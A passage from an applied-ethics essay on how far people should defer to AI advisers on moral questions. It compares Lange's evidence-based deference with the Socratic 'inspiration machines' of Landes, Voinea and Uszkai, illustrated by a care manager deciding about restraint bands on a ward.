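| **Prompt for reflection** | Sets the verdict aside and uses the points raised to look at the ward again |

Replacement is the machine version of pre-emption, and Lange calls it "AI Preemptionism". It is simple and quick, and it would be the most accurate policy if the model were much more reliable than the user and the user couldn't tell when the model was wrong. Nobody has shown that any current model meets that standard on contested moral questions.

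Lange prefers to treat AI advice as evidence that adds to the user's own. On his account, users should defer by default to a system that has proved superior in its field, but should withhold or reconsider their deference in any of these circumstances:

- The question falls outside the field in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
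- The user has relevant information that the system may not have considered.

Lange expects few current systems to qualify for deference even by default. The closest are narrow, rigorously tested ones, such as some that read medical scans. His examples concern expert judgment rather than morality, but every one of his conditions could apply on the ward. Models have known biases on moral questions, their accuracy on contested ones is unproven, the new nurse disagrees, and the manager may have seen something that he left out of his description.

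The rule is less clear when none of these conditions applies. Lange says that users should then integrate the advice with their own reasons, but also that they should defer. A manager who defers in all ordinary cases will give the same verdicts in those cases as one who lets the model replace his judgment, so the two differ mainly in how alert they stay to exceptions. That alertness matters, but people in the experiments often lacked it.

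Landes, Voinea and Uszkai would rather design advisers that don't invite deference. They distinguish "authority machines", which tell users what to do, from "inspiration machines", which help users work it out. In their example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window. If he tells her, her belief depends on his reliability, which doesn't matter if he points, because she can then see the rain for herself. The new nurse was also pointing when she said "watch his hands".

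An inspiration machine might ask the manager what a patient would say about the bands, or point out that his argument would also justify locking the dining-room door. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour this kind of Socratic adviser, which teaches mainly by questioning. The manager draws the conclusion himself, so he can benefit even if the model's verdicts are unreliable, and he practises the skills that an authority machine might weaken.

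A question can still push people towards an answer. "Are you sure you want to tie him up?" is hardly neutral, and whoever designs the adviser decides which questions it asks. Reflection also takes time that staff may not have at noon. The manager's stake in the bands could distort his reflection as easily as it distorted his first impression, so he might answer every question thoughtfully and still reach the conclusion that suits him. In that case, outside evidence, including a model's verdict, can be a useful check on his judgment.

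Prompting therefore works best before the manager asks for a verdict. If a bare recommendation sways people about as much as one with reasons, he can't rely on the reasons to keep him thinking once he has read the recommendation. He could write down his own view, then ask the model what someone short of staff might fail to notice at mealtimes. If the output suggests watching how patients react to the bands, he can go to the ward and do so. He may see the man pluck at his knot, which he can believe without trusting the model. If he is still unsure, he can ask for a verdict and count it as one fallible opinion, but he should first add what he saw to his description.
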